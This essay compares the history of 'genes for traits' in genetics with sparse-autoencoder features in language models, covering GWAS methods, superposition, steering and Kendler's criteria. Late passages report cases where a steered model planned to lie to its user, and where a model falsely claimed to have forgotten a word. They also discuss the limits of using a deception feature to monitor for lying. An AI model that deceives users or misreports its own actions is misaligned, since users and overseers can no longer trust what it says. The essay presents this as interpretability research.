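# What the Search for Genes for Traits Teaches about Features in Neural Networks

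## Genes, traits and dictionaries of features

For much of the twentieth century, geneticists hoped to find the gene behind each human trait. They succeeded for a number of rare diseases, but most traits depend on very many genes. Many of those genes affect several traits at once, and the size of an effect can change with the rest of the genome and with the environment. Since about 2023, researchers who study the insides of neural networks have been compiling a similar catalogue. They break the internal states of a language model into a long list of learned components, called features, and give each one a short description. One feature stands for errors in computer code, for example, and another for a famous bridge. Both projects try to explain a complicated system through a list of named parts, and geneticists have had several more decades to learn where such a list misleads.

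### Variants, effects and heritability

The human genome is a sequence of about 3.2 billion chemical letters, and each person carries two copies of it, one from each parent. A gene is a segment of the sequence that codes for a protein. Genes cover less than 2% of the genome, though the rest can influence when and where cells make each protein. At most positions everyone has the same letter. A position where people differ is a variant, and each of its versions is an allele. Over 10 million single-letter variants are common, and most have two alleles.

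Since everyone has two copies of the genome, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given allele. A trait is any measurable property of a person, such as height or having a disease. The standard model for one variant and one trait is a straight line:

y = μ + βx + ε

Here y is the trait value, x is the allele count (0, 1 or 2) and μ is the average trait value among people with no copies. The effect size β is the change in that average for each extra copy. The remainder ε covers everything else that affects the trait value, such as other genes, diet and measurement error. Geneticists call the model additive because the second copy adds as much as the first.

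In *GWAS 1*, a set of course notes from the University of Helsinki, Pirinen simulates a case based on LDL cholesterol and an allele with a frequency of 4% in Finland. He simulates 10,000 people, with average levels of 0.02, −0.40 and −2.00 for those with zero, one and two copies, on a scale where the spread within each group is 1. The fitted line falls by 0.45 per copy. It fits people with two copies poorly, since their average is far below the line, but only about 16 of the 10,000 are in that group, so they hardly affect the fit. Pirinen notes that geneticists nearly always use this additive model for reasons like this. He also warns that they seldom look closely for departures from it, which may be part of why they believe most effects are additive.

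In the same simulation, the variant accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in cholesterol. The formula for the variance a variant explains, which *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* applies to real variants, is 2p(1−p)β², where p is the allele's frequency and β is the effect of each copy. With p = 0.04 and β = 0.45, it gives 0.016, and the trait's total variance is close to 1. A rare allele can have a large effect on the people who carry it and still explain almost none of the differences between people.

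With many variants, the model becomes a sum of effects times allele counts:

y = μ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ + ε

A trait's heritability, the share of its variance that genetic differences account for, limits how much of the trait such a sum could explain. *Natural variation suggests candidate genes underlying Caenorhabditis elegans susceptibility to diverse toxicants*, for example, compares strains of a small worm. Worms of the same strain are nearly identical genetically, so differences between strains estimate the genetic variance and differences within a strain estimate the environmental variance. Broad-sense heritability is the genetic variance divided by the total. Narrow-sense heritability counts only the additive part of the genetic variance, which is all the sum above can capture. Both figures describe a population in a particular range of environments. They don't measure how many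 genes are involved, so a trait with a heritability of 0.8 could depend on one gene or on ten thousand.

### How a genome-wide association study works

Geneticists first looked for relevant genes with candidate gene studies, which test one gene chosen in advance on biological grounds. A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, instead tests variants across the whole genome. Cheap DNA chips made this possible. A chip measures 500,000 to a million preselected variants for under 50 euros a person, and software then infers many of the unmeasured variants by comparison with a reference set of fully sequenced genomes.

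The core of the analysis is the one-variant regression above, repeated for every variant. *Genome-wide association studies* (Uffelmann, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also includes terms for age, sex and ancestry, and often one for the combined effect of all the other variants. For a disease, which a person either has or lacks, the regression instead predicts the logarithm of the odds of having it, and geneticists report the effect as an odds ratio. If people without a risk allele have a 15% lifetime risk and the odds ratio is 3, one copy raises the risk to about 35%.

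At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, a million independent tests of variants with no effect would produce about 50,000 false hits. The genome contains roughly a million independent common variants, so geneticists divide 0.05 by a million and require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. They then try to replicate the hits in a separate group of people, partly because effects that barely clear the threshold tend to look larger than they are.

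A GWAS produces a list of genomic regions. Neighboring variants tend to be inherited together, a correlation known as linkage disequilibrium, so when one variant influences the trait, many neighbors that have no effect on it also pass the significance threshold. The GWAS alone cannot show which variant is responsible or which gene it acts through. By 2021, geneticists had run more than 5,700 of these studies on more than 3,300 traits, according to Uffelmann and colleagues.

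### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector, or list, of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In some layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear operation to each number separately, and researchers call each of these numbers a neuron.

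Some neurons respond to one concept, but many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several concepts with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each its own direction in activation space, nearly perpendicular to the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can learn to do this. They trained a very small network to compress five input quantities into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present together, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When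 each was absent most of the time, it stored all five as directions spread across the plane.

This arrangement causes interference. If two directions are not quite perpendicular, the presence of one quantity looks like a faint presence of the other. The toy network uses a ReLU, an operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Together with a small negative offset, the ReLU removes most of the faint signals. Sparsity reduces interference further, since quantities that are rarely present seldom interfere. Two dimensions leave little room for nearly perpendicular directions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more of them than it has dimensions.

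It is still a hypothesis that real language models work this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish it, because they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token, and a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the token after A perfectly and otherwise guesses among three options, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network guesses between two options for every input, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, because its loss is lower.

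### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, it should be possible to recover those directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on activations collected from the original network, which they leave unchanged.

The SAE begins with an encoder. For an activation h, it computes one number for each entry i of a large dictionary:

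fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The product wᵢ · h measures how far h points along the entry's detecting direction wᵢ, and the offset bᵢ sets how far is far enough. Most of the results are zero. The full list of them is the sparse code. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the dictionary's own directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its number in the code, plus a constant b₀:

ĥ = b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

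Training adjusts all of these weights to make a loss as small as possible on average over a very large number of activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use this one:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each entry in use in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could reduce it by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching every dᵢ to match, with no change in the reconstruction.

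A feature is one entry in the dictionary, with a direction dᵢ and an encoder rule that determines when it is active. Many authors also use the word for a unit that the network itself computes with. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the dictionary's entries are such units or only a convenient description after the fact.

In a small example, activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three entries, with directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions, and every offset is zero.

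| Activation h | Products with entries 1, 2, 3 | Sparse code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |

In the first row the activation is entry 1 at strength 2. The other two entries pick up interference, which happens to be negative, so the ReLU removes it and leaves the code (2, 0, 0). Because the three directions sum to zero, (3, 1, 1) and infinitely many other codes also rebuild (2, 0) exactly. Reconstruction error is zero for all of them, but the sparsity penalty favors (2, 0, 0). With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.4 for (2, 0, 0) and 1.0 for (3, 1, 1). The penalty also makes training push strengths a little below their true values, since lowering the code to (1.9, 0, 0) adds an error of 0.01 but reduces the penalty by 0.02. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage in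 various ways, for instance by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries.

The second row is entry 1 at strength 2 plus entry 2 at strength 1. Interference makes the encoder miss entry 2 altogether. The code (2, 1, 0) would have been exact and given a lower total loss, but a one-step encoder does not search for the best code. Bricken and colleagues chose such a weak method partly because a stronger one might find directions that the network, which is also limited to simple operations, could not recover.

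Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on a middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

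### Labels, ablation and steering

A feature gets its label after training, usually from a language model that reads passages on which the feature is active and proposes what they have in common. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the model ten passages that activate the feature and ten that do not. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses passages that cover the feature's whole range, from inactive to strongly active. It highlights the relevant words and limits the label to 20 words.

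A label is a guess, and researchers can test it by asking a model to predict from the label alone where the feature will be active. The difficulty of the test depends on the comparison passages. Telling a passage about bridges from a random one is easy, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a harder set, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. The known weakness of labels is that they are unreliable for passages other than the ones they came from. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) checked by hand a set of cases in which a feature had failed to respond to a sentence where its label suggested that it should. Even in these cases, 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, which are the passages the labels came from.

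Labels of this kind describe what goes along with a feature. To find out what the feature does, researchers change it and let the network carry on from there. Replacing a feature's strength fᵢ with a chosen value c gives a new activation:

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

Setting c to zero is called ablation, and setting it high is called steering. In the tiny example, ablating entry 1 turns (2, 0) into (0, 0), while steering entry 2 up to strength 2 turns it into (1, 1.73). The later layers then compute with the altered vector, and the researcher compares the result with the output from the unaltered vector.

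Templeton and colleagues changed the value of a feature that is active on many kinds of mistakes in computer code, from misspelled variables to division by zero. When they forced it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that was not there. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the fault. Forcing a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a high value led the model to describe itself as the bridge. These cases are hand-picked, but they are good evidence that some labels based only on inputs also predict effects on outputs.

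When a feature has a label and a demonstrated effect, it is natural to call it "the feature for code errors", much as geneticists once spoke of "the gene for" a disease. Geneticists had to correct that way of speaking several times, for different reasons. Some had to do with how organisms are built, others with weak statistics or correlations between neighboring genetic variants. Which of those corrections should change what we expect of features?

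## What "a gene for a trait" and "a feature for a concept" assert

Geneticists have used "for" in "a gene for a trait" to mean anything from a statistical association to a complete explanation. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, have used it with the same range of meanings in "a feature for a concept." In both fields, the early examples were good enough to make a complete explanation seem achievable.

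### The hope for genes

When biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's pea experiments in 1900, the English geneticist William Bateson concluded that an organism consists of "unit characters", separate traits that inheritance can shuffle one at a time. "We can pull out the yellowness and plug in greenness," he wrote in 1902. The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler (2005), in *A Gene for*, traces this idea to the much older theory of preformationism, which held that the egg or sperm already contains each part of the adult in miniature. If a gene is something like a miniature trait, it makes sense to speak of a gene for greenness in peas, and the same reasoning seems to extend to human behavior. In 1915 the American geneticist Charles Davenport published a book on "nomadism, or the wandering impulse", which he attributed to a single hereditary unit based on family trees.

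George Beadle and Edward Tatum gave the idea a chemical basis in 1941. They damaged the genes of a bread mold with X-rays and looked for strains that could no longer grow on a minimal diet. Some of these strains grew again when given one particular vitamin, and crosses showed that each had a single defective gene. The natural explanation was that each gene controls one enzyme, so damaging a gene breaks one step in the mold's chemistry. Biologists have since amended "one gene, one enzyme" in several ways, but it was always a claim about a gene's immediate product, which is many steps removed from traits such as height and temperament.

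The best human evidence came from rare diseases. In a linkage study, researchers follow a disease through large families and look for a stretch of DNA that affected relatives share more often than chance would allow. Geneticists used this method to place the Huntington's disease gene on chromosome 4 in 1983, and they isolated the gene ten years later. The cystic fibrosis gene followed a similar path and was in hand by 1989. In Huntington's disease, one gene contains too many repeats of a short DNA sequence, and a single faulty copy is enough. As Kendler puts it, neither diet nor parents nor friends make any difference: people with the mutation who live long enough will develop the disease, and nobody develops it without the mutation. (That is a slight simplification, since some people whose repeats are only just too long never fall ill.)

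These successes raised expectations for other diseases. Psychiatry embraced linkage analysis in the 1980s because of them, according to *Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness*. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the whole human DNA sequence, aimed partly to prevent disease and help doctors fit treatments to individual patients. When President Clinton announced a first draft of the sequence in 2000, he predicted that it would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most if not all human diseases. Yet by 2006 researchers had not clearly tied a single variant to a mental illness. Linkage studies work when one or a few variants cause most of the disease in a family, and *The daunting polygenicity of mental illness* treats their failure in psychiatry as good evidence that mental illness is not caused this way.

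### The hope for features

The corresponding history for networks is much shorter. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues claimed that networks that recognize images contain features, that these features connect into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. By a feature they meant a direction that the network uses, not an entry in a learned dictionary. In their most thorough example, they tested a family of neurons that respond to curves on real and artificial images, and worked out from the network's weights how it detects a curve. They then set the weights of new curve detectors by hand to follow the same procedure, and got similar behavior. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, describes another example from this period, a car detector that responds to wheels below the car's body. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic,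 the AI company where much of the later work on features took place.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to a one-layer language model. One of their best cases was a feature for Arabic script. When the feature was strongly active, the text was nearly always Arabic. No single neuron matched the feature, and forcing it on made the model write Arabic.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a commercial model and stood for something much more particular than an alphabet. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 cases in which the feature was active. The text was essentially always about the bridge when activity was strong, but could also be about similar bridges, other monuments or nearby tourist attractions when it was weaker. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. It also had the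 highest average activity of any feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article, in every language they tried. They made the model describe itself as the bridge by setting the feature to ten times its maximum value.

Anthropic has described such results almost as if each feature matched one concept. *Unlocking AI understanding*, an Anthropic information sheet, describes dictionary learning as uncovering how a model represents ideas like "friendship", "screwdrivers" or "Paris". Amodei writes that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. But 30 million is the size of the dictionary, which includes many entries that were never active in testing. Nobody has checked more than a small fraction of the rest by experiment.

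In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview from July 2025, the investor Roelof Botha suggested a parallel between interpretability and the Human Genome Project, with its progression from reading DNA to editing it. Eric Ho, the head of the interpretability company Goodfire, replied that his company thinks about that analogy a lot. He also predicted in the interview that researchers would fully decode neural networks by 2028. Other comparisons are more common in the companies' own writing. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* compares interpretability to the microscope and to bonsai, and Amodei prefers the MRI scanner. Goodfire, at least, has embraced the genome project parallel as a way to describe its ambitions, but Ho did not say that each behavior has its own feature.

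### Four claims in one word

A person who calls a feature "the feature for X", or a gene "the gene for X", could mean any of these:

- It responds to X. The feature is active when X comes up. Genes don't respond to traits, so the nearest genetic claim is that people with a certain variant have the trait more often.
- It changes X. Altering the gene or feature alters the trait, or what the model writes about the concept.
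- It changes only X. Nothing else of importance is different afterwards.
- It is all there is to X. No other gene or feature contributes.

Evidence that a feature responds to something is weak evidence that it affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. Of the ten features most active on the sentence, only three were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect on the answer. A feature for California was in the second group, although it ranked 97th for activity. They say they picked this example partly because it worked well, but one case is enough to show that the two rankings can differ.

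To show that a feature changes only X, a researcher has to look at everything else the model does, but researchers demonstrating steering usually report the change they expected from the label. The claim that one feature alone represents X already looks doubtful for the Golden Gate Bridge. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were the well-known Golden Gate Bridge feature and features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases that contain "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Removing the first feature would leave the other four, which carry related information.

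### Kendler's five criteria

Kendler proposed five criteria for judging when a psychiatrist could properly say that X is a gene for Y: strength, specificity, non-contingency, causal proximity and the right level of explanation.

Kendler measured strength with the odds ratio. For Huntington's disease it is infinite, since everyone with the mutation eventually becomes ill and nobody else does, so he used 100 as a stand-in. Heavy smoking has an odds ratio of about 20 for one type of lung cancer, and the best-known risk allele for Alzheimer's disease has an odds ratio of about 3. For single genes and psychiatric disorders, he collected ten significant estimates from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They ranged from 1.07 to 1.57, with a median of about 1.3, which would raise a 1% risk to 1.3%.

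Specificity requires that the gene affect no other disorder and that no other gene affect this one. Kendler pointed out that stressful events raise the risk of depression far more than any gene he reviewed, yet nobody calls a romantic breakup "an environment for depression". He suspected that people assume without argument that genes contain the instructions for a trait and that the environment is just background.

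An effect is non-contingent if it doesn't depend on the person's surroundings or other genes. If an effect does depend on them, Kendler thought the phrase should be "a gene for Y given exposure to environment Z".

To explain causal proximity, he imagined removing a two-foot hydraulic cable from a jumbo jet, so that the pilot could no longer move the wing flaps. The plane could not take off, but few people would call it "a cable for flying", because too many steps lie between the cable and the flight. There are probably far more steps between a gene and the delusions of schizophrenia.

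Even when a gene causes a trait, that trait may not be the right level at which to explain what the gene does. Suppose that a gene gives people perfect pitch and that people with perfect pitch are especially fond of Mozart. The gene would then be associated with liking Mozart, and would even be a cause of it. But calling it a gene that affects pitch perception would be better science, because that also predicts a fondness for Haydn and Brahms.

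Kendler concluded that genes for psychiatric disorders fail all five criteria, though he was less sure about some than others. His evidence on contingency was the weakest. It included a study in which a gene's effect on depression depended on stress, but Progress Educational Trust later reported that two meta-analyses had found no successful replication. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on that study. His later essay *Levels of explanation* has seven criteria, and the gene-level account of cystic fibrosis does well on all of them. One of the added criteria is manipulability, which is whether changing the cause changes the outcome. Features have an advantage over genes here, because a researcher can set a feature to any value and rerun the model on the same text, whereas nobody can rerun a human life with one gene altered.

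### A weaker meaning of "for"

Many biologists would reply that Kendler's standard is too strict, because they never meant such a strong claim by "a gene for a trait". The geneticist Alfred Sturtevant made this point in 1915 about a gene for pink eyes in fruit flies. Many genes help build a fly's eye, and this one only makes the difference between a pink-eyed fly and a normal one.

Richard Dawkins defended this reading in 1982, and the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher worked it out more carefully in 1988. On their account, a place in the genome affects a trait if swapping one allele for another there, with everything else fixed, would change the trait in standard environments. The gene need not produce the trait alone, and a hundred other genes may contribute to it. Dawkins readily accepted the implication that if a mutation causes dyslexia, the normal version of the gene is a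 gene for reading, even though reading is far too recent for a gene to have evolved for that purpose.

Kaplan and Pigliucci (2001), in *Genes 'for' Phenotypes*, object that a gene is not "for" a trait just because it makes a difference to it. They take "for" to refer to function, and they think only natural selection can determine function in biology. They therefore require four kinds of evidence: an association between gene and trait, the main steps that connect them, signs that selection recently acted on the trait, and a plausible case that this selection kept the gene in the population. Their best human example is an allele that deprives a malaria parasite of a substance it needs to multiply easily. About 87% of people in sub-Saharan Africa carry the allele, and it is nearly absent where malaria has not historically been a problem. Even so, they call it a gene for malaria resistance only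 tentatively. By their standard, no mutation could be "for" Huntington's disease, since selection never favored the disease.

Sterelny and Kitcher's version is more useful for features because a steering or ablation experiment can test it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passes, but the test is easy to pass. The hydraulic cable passes too, since removing it stops the plane from flying. The result also holds only for the background conditions of the experiment, and Kaplan and Pigliucci note that "standard environments" is hard to define even for organisms. It is harder to define for a language model that millions of people use for unrelated purposes.

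Kaplan and Pigliucci's stricter test has no ready equivalent for an SAE. Training does not reward an entry for its effect on the model's output, so an entry's existence is no evidence that the network uses it.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In a 2024 essay, Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued against the most ambitious reading of "for", which he called the strong feature hypothesis. He was speaking for himself, not his team. The hypothesis is that a network does all its work by manipulating directions in activation space, and that each of these directions has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both parts are true, a large enough catalogue of features completely describes the network. Smith wasn't sure how many researchers would defend the hypothesis if someone spelled it out, but he thought some of their plans relied on it,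 above all the proposal to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one.

Smith agreed that networks represent many things as directions, but he objected to concluding that they represent everything this way. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter matches nothing in the program's input or output, so a researcher who looked only at those would struggle to say what it was for. A network may well have internal quantities of this kind. Smith also doubted that a feature's meaning stays the same wherever it is active. In small language models, he found features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in certain sentences. Judging by the passages that activated them most, he would have given several of them a narrower role.

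His deepest objection, which came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, was that a system can know something even if no part of it represents that knowledge. Suppose a chess program chooses one move over another because it has searched 200 moves ahead. The reasons for its choice lie in the search as a whole, and an observer may not be able to find them in any one place in the program. Similarly, bacteria behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they have no internal representation of that goal.

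Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all. They took this as a sign that many more features remain to be found. On Smith's view, that follows only if the model must have a separate direction for everything it knows. Templeton and colleagues recognize part of this problem, noting that a model can pick out New York City by combining a feature for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York State. Smith's point is broader, because some knowledge might not take the form of features at all.

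Smith later thought he had been too cautious and should have said outright that the hypothesis is wrong. He had come to think that one question was probably fatal to any version that gives each feature a single meaning: if a model understands a concept by activating the feature for it, how does the feature understand the concept? He also thought that the field had largely abandoned the hypothesis by then, and that SAEs were still useful for exploring and debugging models.

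The problem refutes the idea that a list of labels explains how a network works. It does less to undermine the claim that networks have a direction for each concept, which researchers have to settle by experiment. Similarly, researchers had the right gene for Huntington's disease even though isolating it did not explain how it kills brain cells.

### Four cases

Kendler's criteria also work for features after a small adjustment. The "trait" becomes the presence of a concept in the text or its influence on the output, and the "environment" becomes the rest of the prompt. The table applies the criteria to two genes and two features, and one of the features is invented.

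| Case | Strength | Specificity | Non-contingency | Causal proximity | Level of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington's gene | Nearly perfect | High | High for getting the disease, lower for when it starts | Only partly understood | Good |
| MAOA and aggression | Weak for common variants | Low | Fails | Many steps, poorly understood | Poor |
| Golden Gate Bridge feature | High when strongly active | Mixed | Good for responses, little tested for steering | Half the network lies between it and the output | Good |
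| Invented deception feature | Perhaps high for stories about lying, unknown for the model's own lies | Probably low | Unknown | Many steps | Doubtful |

Even the Huntington's gene does not completely explain the disease. Other genes influence the age at which symptoms begin, and researchers still do not fully understand how the faulty protein damages the brain.

MAOA is a gene for an enzyme that breaks down serotonin and several other chemical messengers in the brain. In 1993 Brunner and colleagues described a Dutch family in which several men had no working version of it. The men were prone to impulsive aggression, but they also had mild intellectual disability, so aggression was one effect of a broader disturbance. Mutations like theirs are extremely rare, and the common variants only raise or lower the amount of enzyme. In 2002 Caspi and colleagues reported that boys with the low-activity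 version were more likely to become antisocial if adults had mistreated them, and in 2005 Kendler noted a replication. Even if that result is right, the gene's effect depends on childhood mistreatment, which journalists' name for MAOA, "the warrior gene", leaves out.

The bridge feature does much better than MAOA and somewhat worse than the Huntington's gene. Its main weakness is specificity, since it responds weakly to other landmarks and several other features share its subject. Setting the feature to ten times its maximum value has a dramatic effect, but this doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary values.

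Suppose that an SAE has an entry whose strongest examples are all passages in which somebody lies, and that forcing it to a high value makes the model lie. Many people would call it the deception feature. Templeton and colleagues found similar real features. When they raised a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum, the model planned in its private notes to lie to the user. They also found a feature for treacherous turns, but its strongest examples included complaints about companies that win customers over and then show them advertisements. A feature can be about betrayal without being active when the model itself betrays someone. They warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

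The researchers also studied a case in which the model said something false. They asked it to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed that it had. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When they raised that feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. Someone watching only for a feature with "deception" in its label might have missed both features.

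How much this matters depends on what a developer wants to do. Steering a model to be more honest only requires a feature that changes how often the model deceives people. Concluding that a model is honest because its deception feature is inactive requires far more. The feature would have to respond to every form of deception, and the model would have to be unable to deceive anyone without it. Forcing the feature on cannot establish either condition, because both concern what the model does when the feature is off.

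## What corresponds to what between genomes and networks

People can call two things "the X for Y" even if they have nothing else in common, so this shared wording is a weak basis for comparing genes with features. Before applying a lesson from genetics to networks, we need to know which part of a network corresponds to a gene and what corresponds to a trait.

### Candidates for the gene

In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the curve detectors, paired pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, with polysemanticity in neurons. In this pairing, neurons correspond to genes. His three-sentence entry ends by suggesting that one might hold useful lessons about the other.

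Elsewhere in the same note, Olah paired things differently. Some image networks use the same weights at many places in an image, and he compared this to the repeated segments of an animal's body, with weights as the DNA. When he compared training to evolution, he treated features as the genes. He thought, with low confidence, that several neurons sometimes start out detecting similar things until one does it best and the others move to different tasks, much as one version of a gene displaces the others. He then compared features to species competing for niches in an ecosystem. Olah called all this speculative, described himself as a layman in biology and advised "a big grain of salt". Each pairing may be useful for its own purpose, but an argument can't treat neurons as the genes in one step and features as the genes in the next.

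Few others have made explicit comparisons with genes, and they disagree too. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, treat the whole field of deep learning as an evolving population. Each generation inherits something in the description of an algorithm, but they say that nobody has yet identified these "genes". They compare training to development and the weights to the growing body, whereas Olah compares the weights to DNA. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, does it both ways. In one experiment the genome is a text that a new model learns in training, and in another it is the weights.

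Other researchers draw their analogies from cells or brains instead of genes. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* compares features to cells. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin link features that tend to be active together and analyze the resulting network with tools for studying brain networks.

The most detailed comparison goes the other way, using networks to explain genomes. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue that a genome resembles the compressed middle layer of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then expands the list into a similar image. (An SAE's dictionary, by contrast, has far more entries than the activation has numbers.) Genes are the nodes of a network and switch one another on and off through connections of varying strength.

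Mitchell and Cheney wanted to explain how breeders can change one trait at a time if most traits depend on many genes and most variants affect many traits. They propose that a set of variants can act as a unit. Some image networks compress a face into a list of numbers, and changing several of those numbers together in one direction alters the face's age, while another direction adds glasses. Similarly, breeders can make a combination of variants more common when they all push one trait the same way and their effects on other traits cancel out on average.

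A serious alternative to treating features as genes is to treat neurons as the genes and features as the breeder's combinations of variants, since a feature is also a direction spread over many neurons. If this is right, researchers who moved from neurons to features have already made the correction that the genetic evidence supports, and changing one feature should usually change only one thing, much more often than changing one gene does. Experiments can test this prediction.

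### What the trait would be

If a weight is like a stretch of DNA, a trait is a lasting property of the whole model, such as how often it refuses a request, and a population is a set of models with different weights. This analogy works well because a trained model uses the same weights on every input, just as nearly all of a person's cells carry the same DNA. A developer who adapts an existing model also starts from a copy of its weights. But a single weight is more like one DNA letter than a gene, and nobody is compiling a catalogue that labels each weight.

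For a neuron, the trait would be an effect on the model's predictions. Like a gene, a neuron is part of the system whether or not anyone studies it. But pleiotropy is about what a gene does, while researchers often call a neuron polysemantic because of what it responds to, so the two terms match only loosely. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of polysemantic that is much closer to pleiotropy. A neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and changing it must affect the model's behavior in connection with both.

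As with Kendler's criteria, the trait for a feature is a concept in the text or its influence on the output. The word "feature" needs care because researchers apply it to different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary entries and parts of circuits among them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates two further senses, the thing in the network that carries information and the content it carries. William Bateson conflated the same two in his remark about yellowness and greenness in peas.

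The claim that each feature stands for a concept is about dictionary entries, so they are the right candidate for testing it. But they are also the worst match for genes in several physical respects.

| In genetics | For features | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Dictionary entry | A gene exists before anyone looks for it, while researchers create the entry by training an SAE |
| Allele count (0, 1 or 2) | Feature strength | The count stays the same for life, while the strength changes from token to token |
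| Trait | A concept in the text, or a change in the output | Geneticists measure the trait separately, while researchers often name the concept after looking at the feature |
| People in a population | Tokens in a sample of text | People have different genomes, while every token passes through the same weights |
| Development | The layers after the feature | Development takes years and builds its own machinery, while the layers are already in place |
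| Environment | The rest of the prompt | A researcher can repeat a prompt exactly |

### Differences that matter

Genes are physical parts of a molecule, arranged in a certain order and inherited from parents. Dictionary entries don't exist independently in the same way. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay that favors methods from physics, describes SAEs as accessory networks that researchers fit onto a model. Researchers choose the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty, and different choices can give different entries for the same model. Geneticists also make choices, such as where one gene ends and the next begins, but those choices don't alter the DNA.

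Mitchell and Cheney point out that networks usually start training from random weights, whereas each organism inherits a genome that evolution has already shaped. Adapted copies of a model are an exception because they inherit its weights, but they don't inherit its dictionary, which isn't part of the model.

A gene also acts through development. It makes a product in only some cells, those cells divide and signal to their neighbors, and the result may be a millimeter of height many years later. The cells that read the genome are products of earlier readings, and they alter which stretches of DNA their descendants can use. The biologist Conrad Waddington drew this in 1957 as a ball rolling down a canvas landscape, with ropes underneath pulling the canvas into shape. Each rope runs to a peg that represents a gene. Each peg pulls on several spots that other pegs also pull on, so you can't predict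 from one peg where the ball will end up.

A feature acts within one forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces the next token. The number of steps is known in advance and the weights don't change, so the path from feature to output is far easier to trace than the path from gene to trait. But a feature's effects can extend beyond that pass, because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for later ones. A small change to one word can therefore alter the rest of a long answer, and this is the closest a network in use comes to an organism's development.

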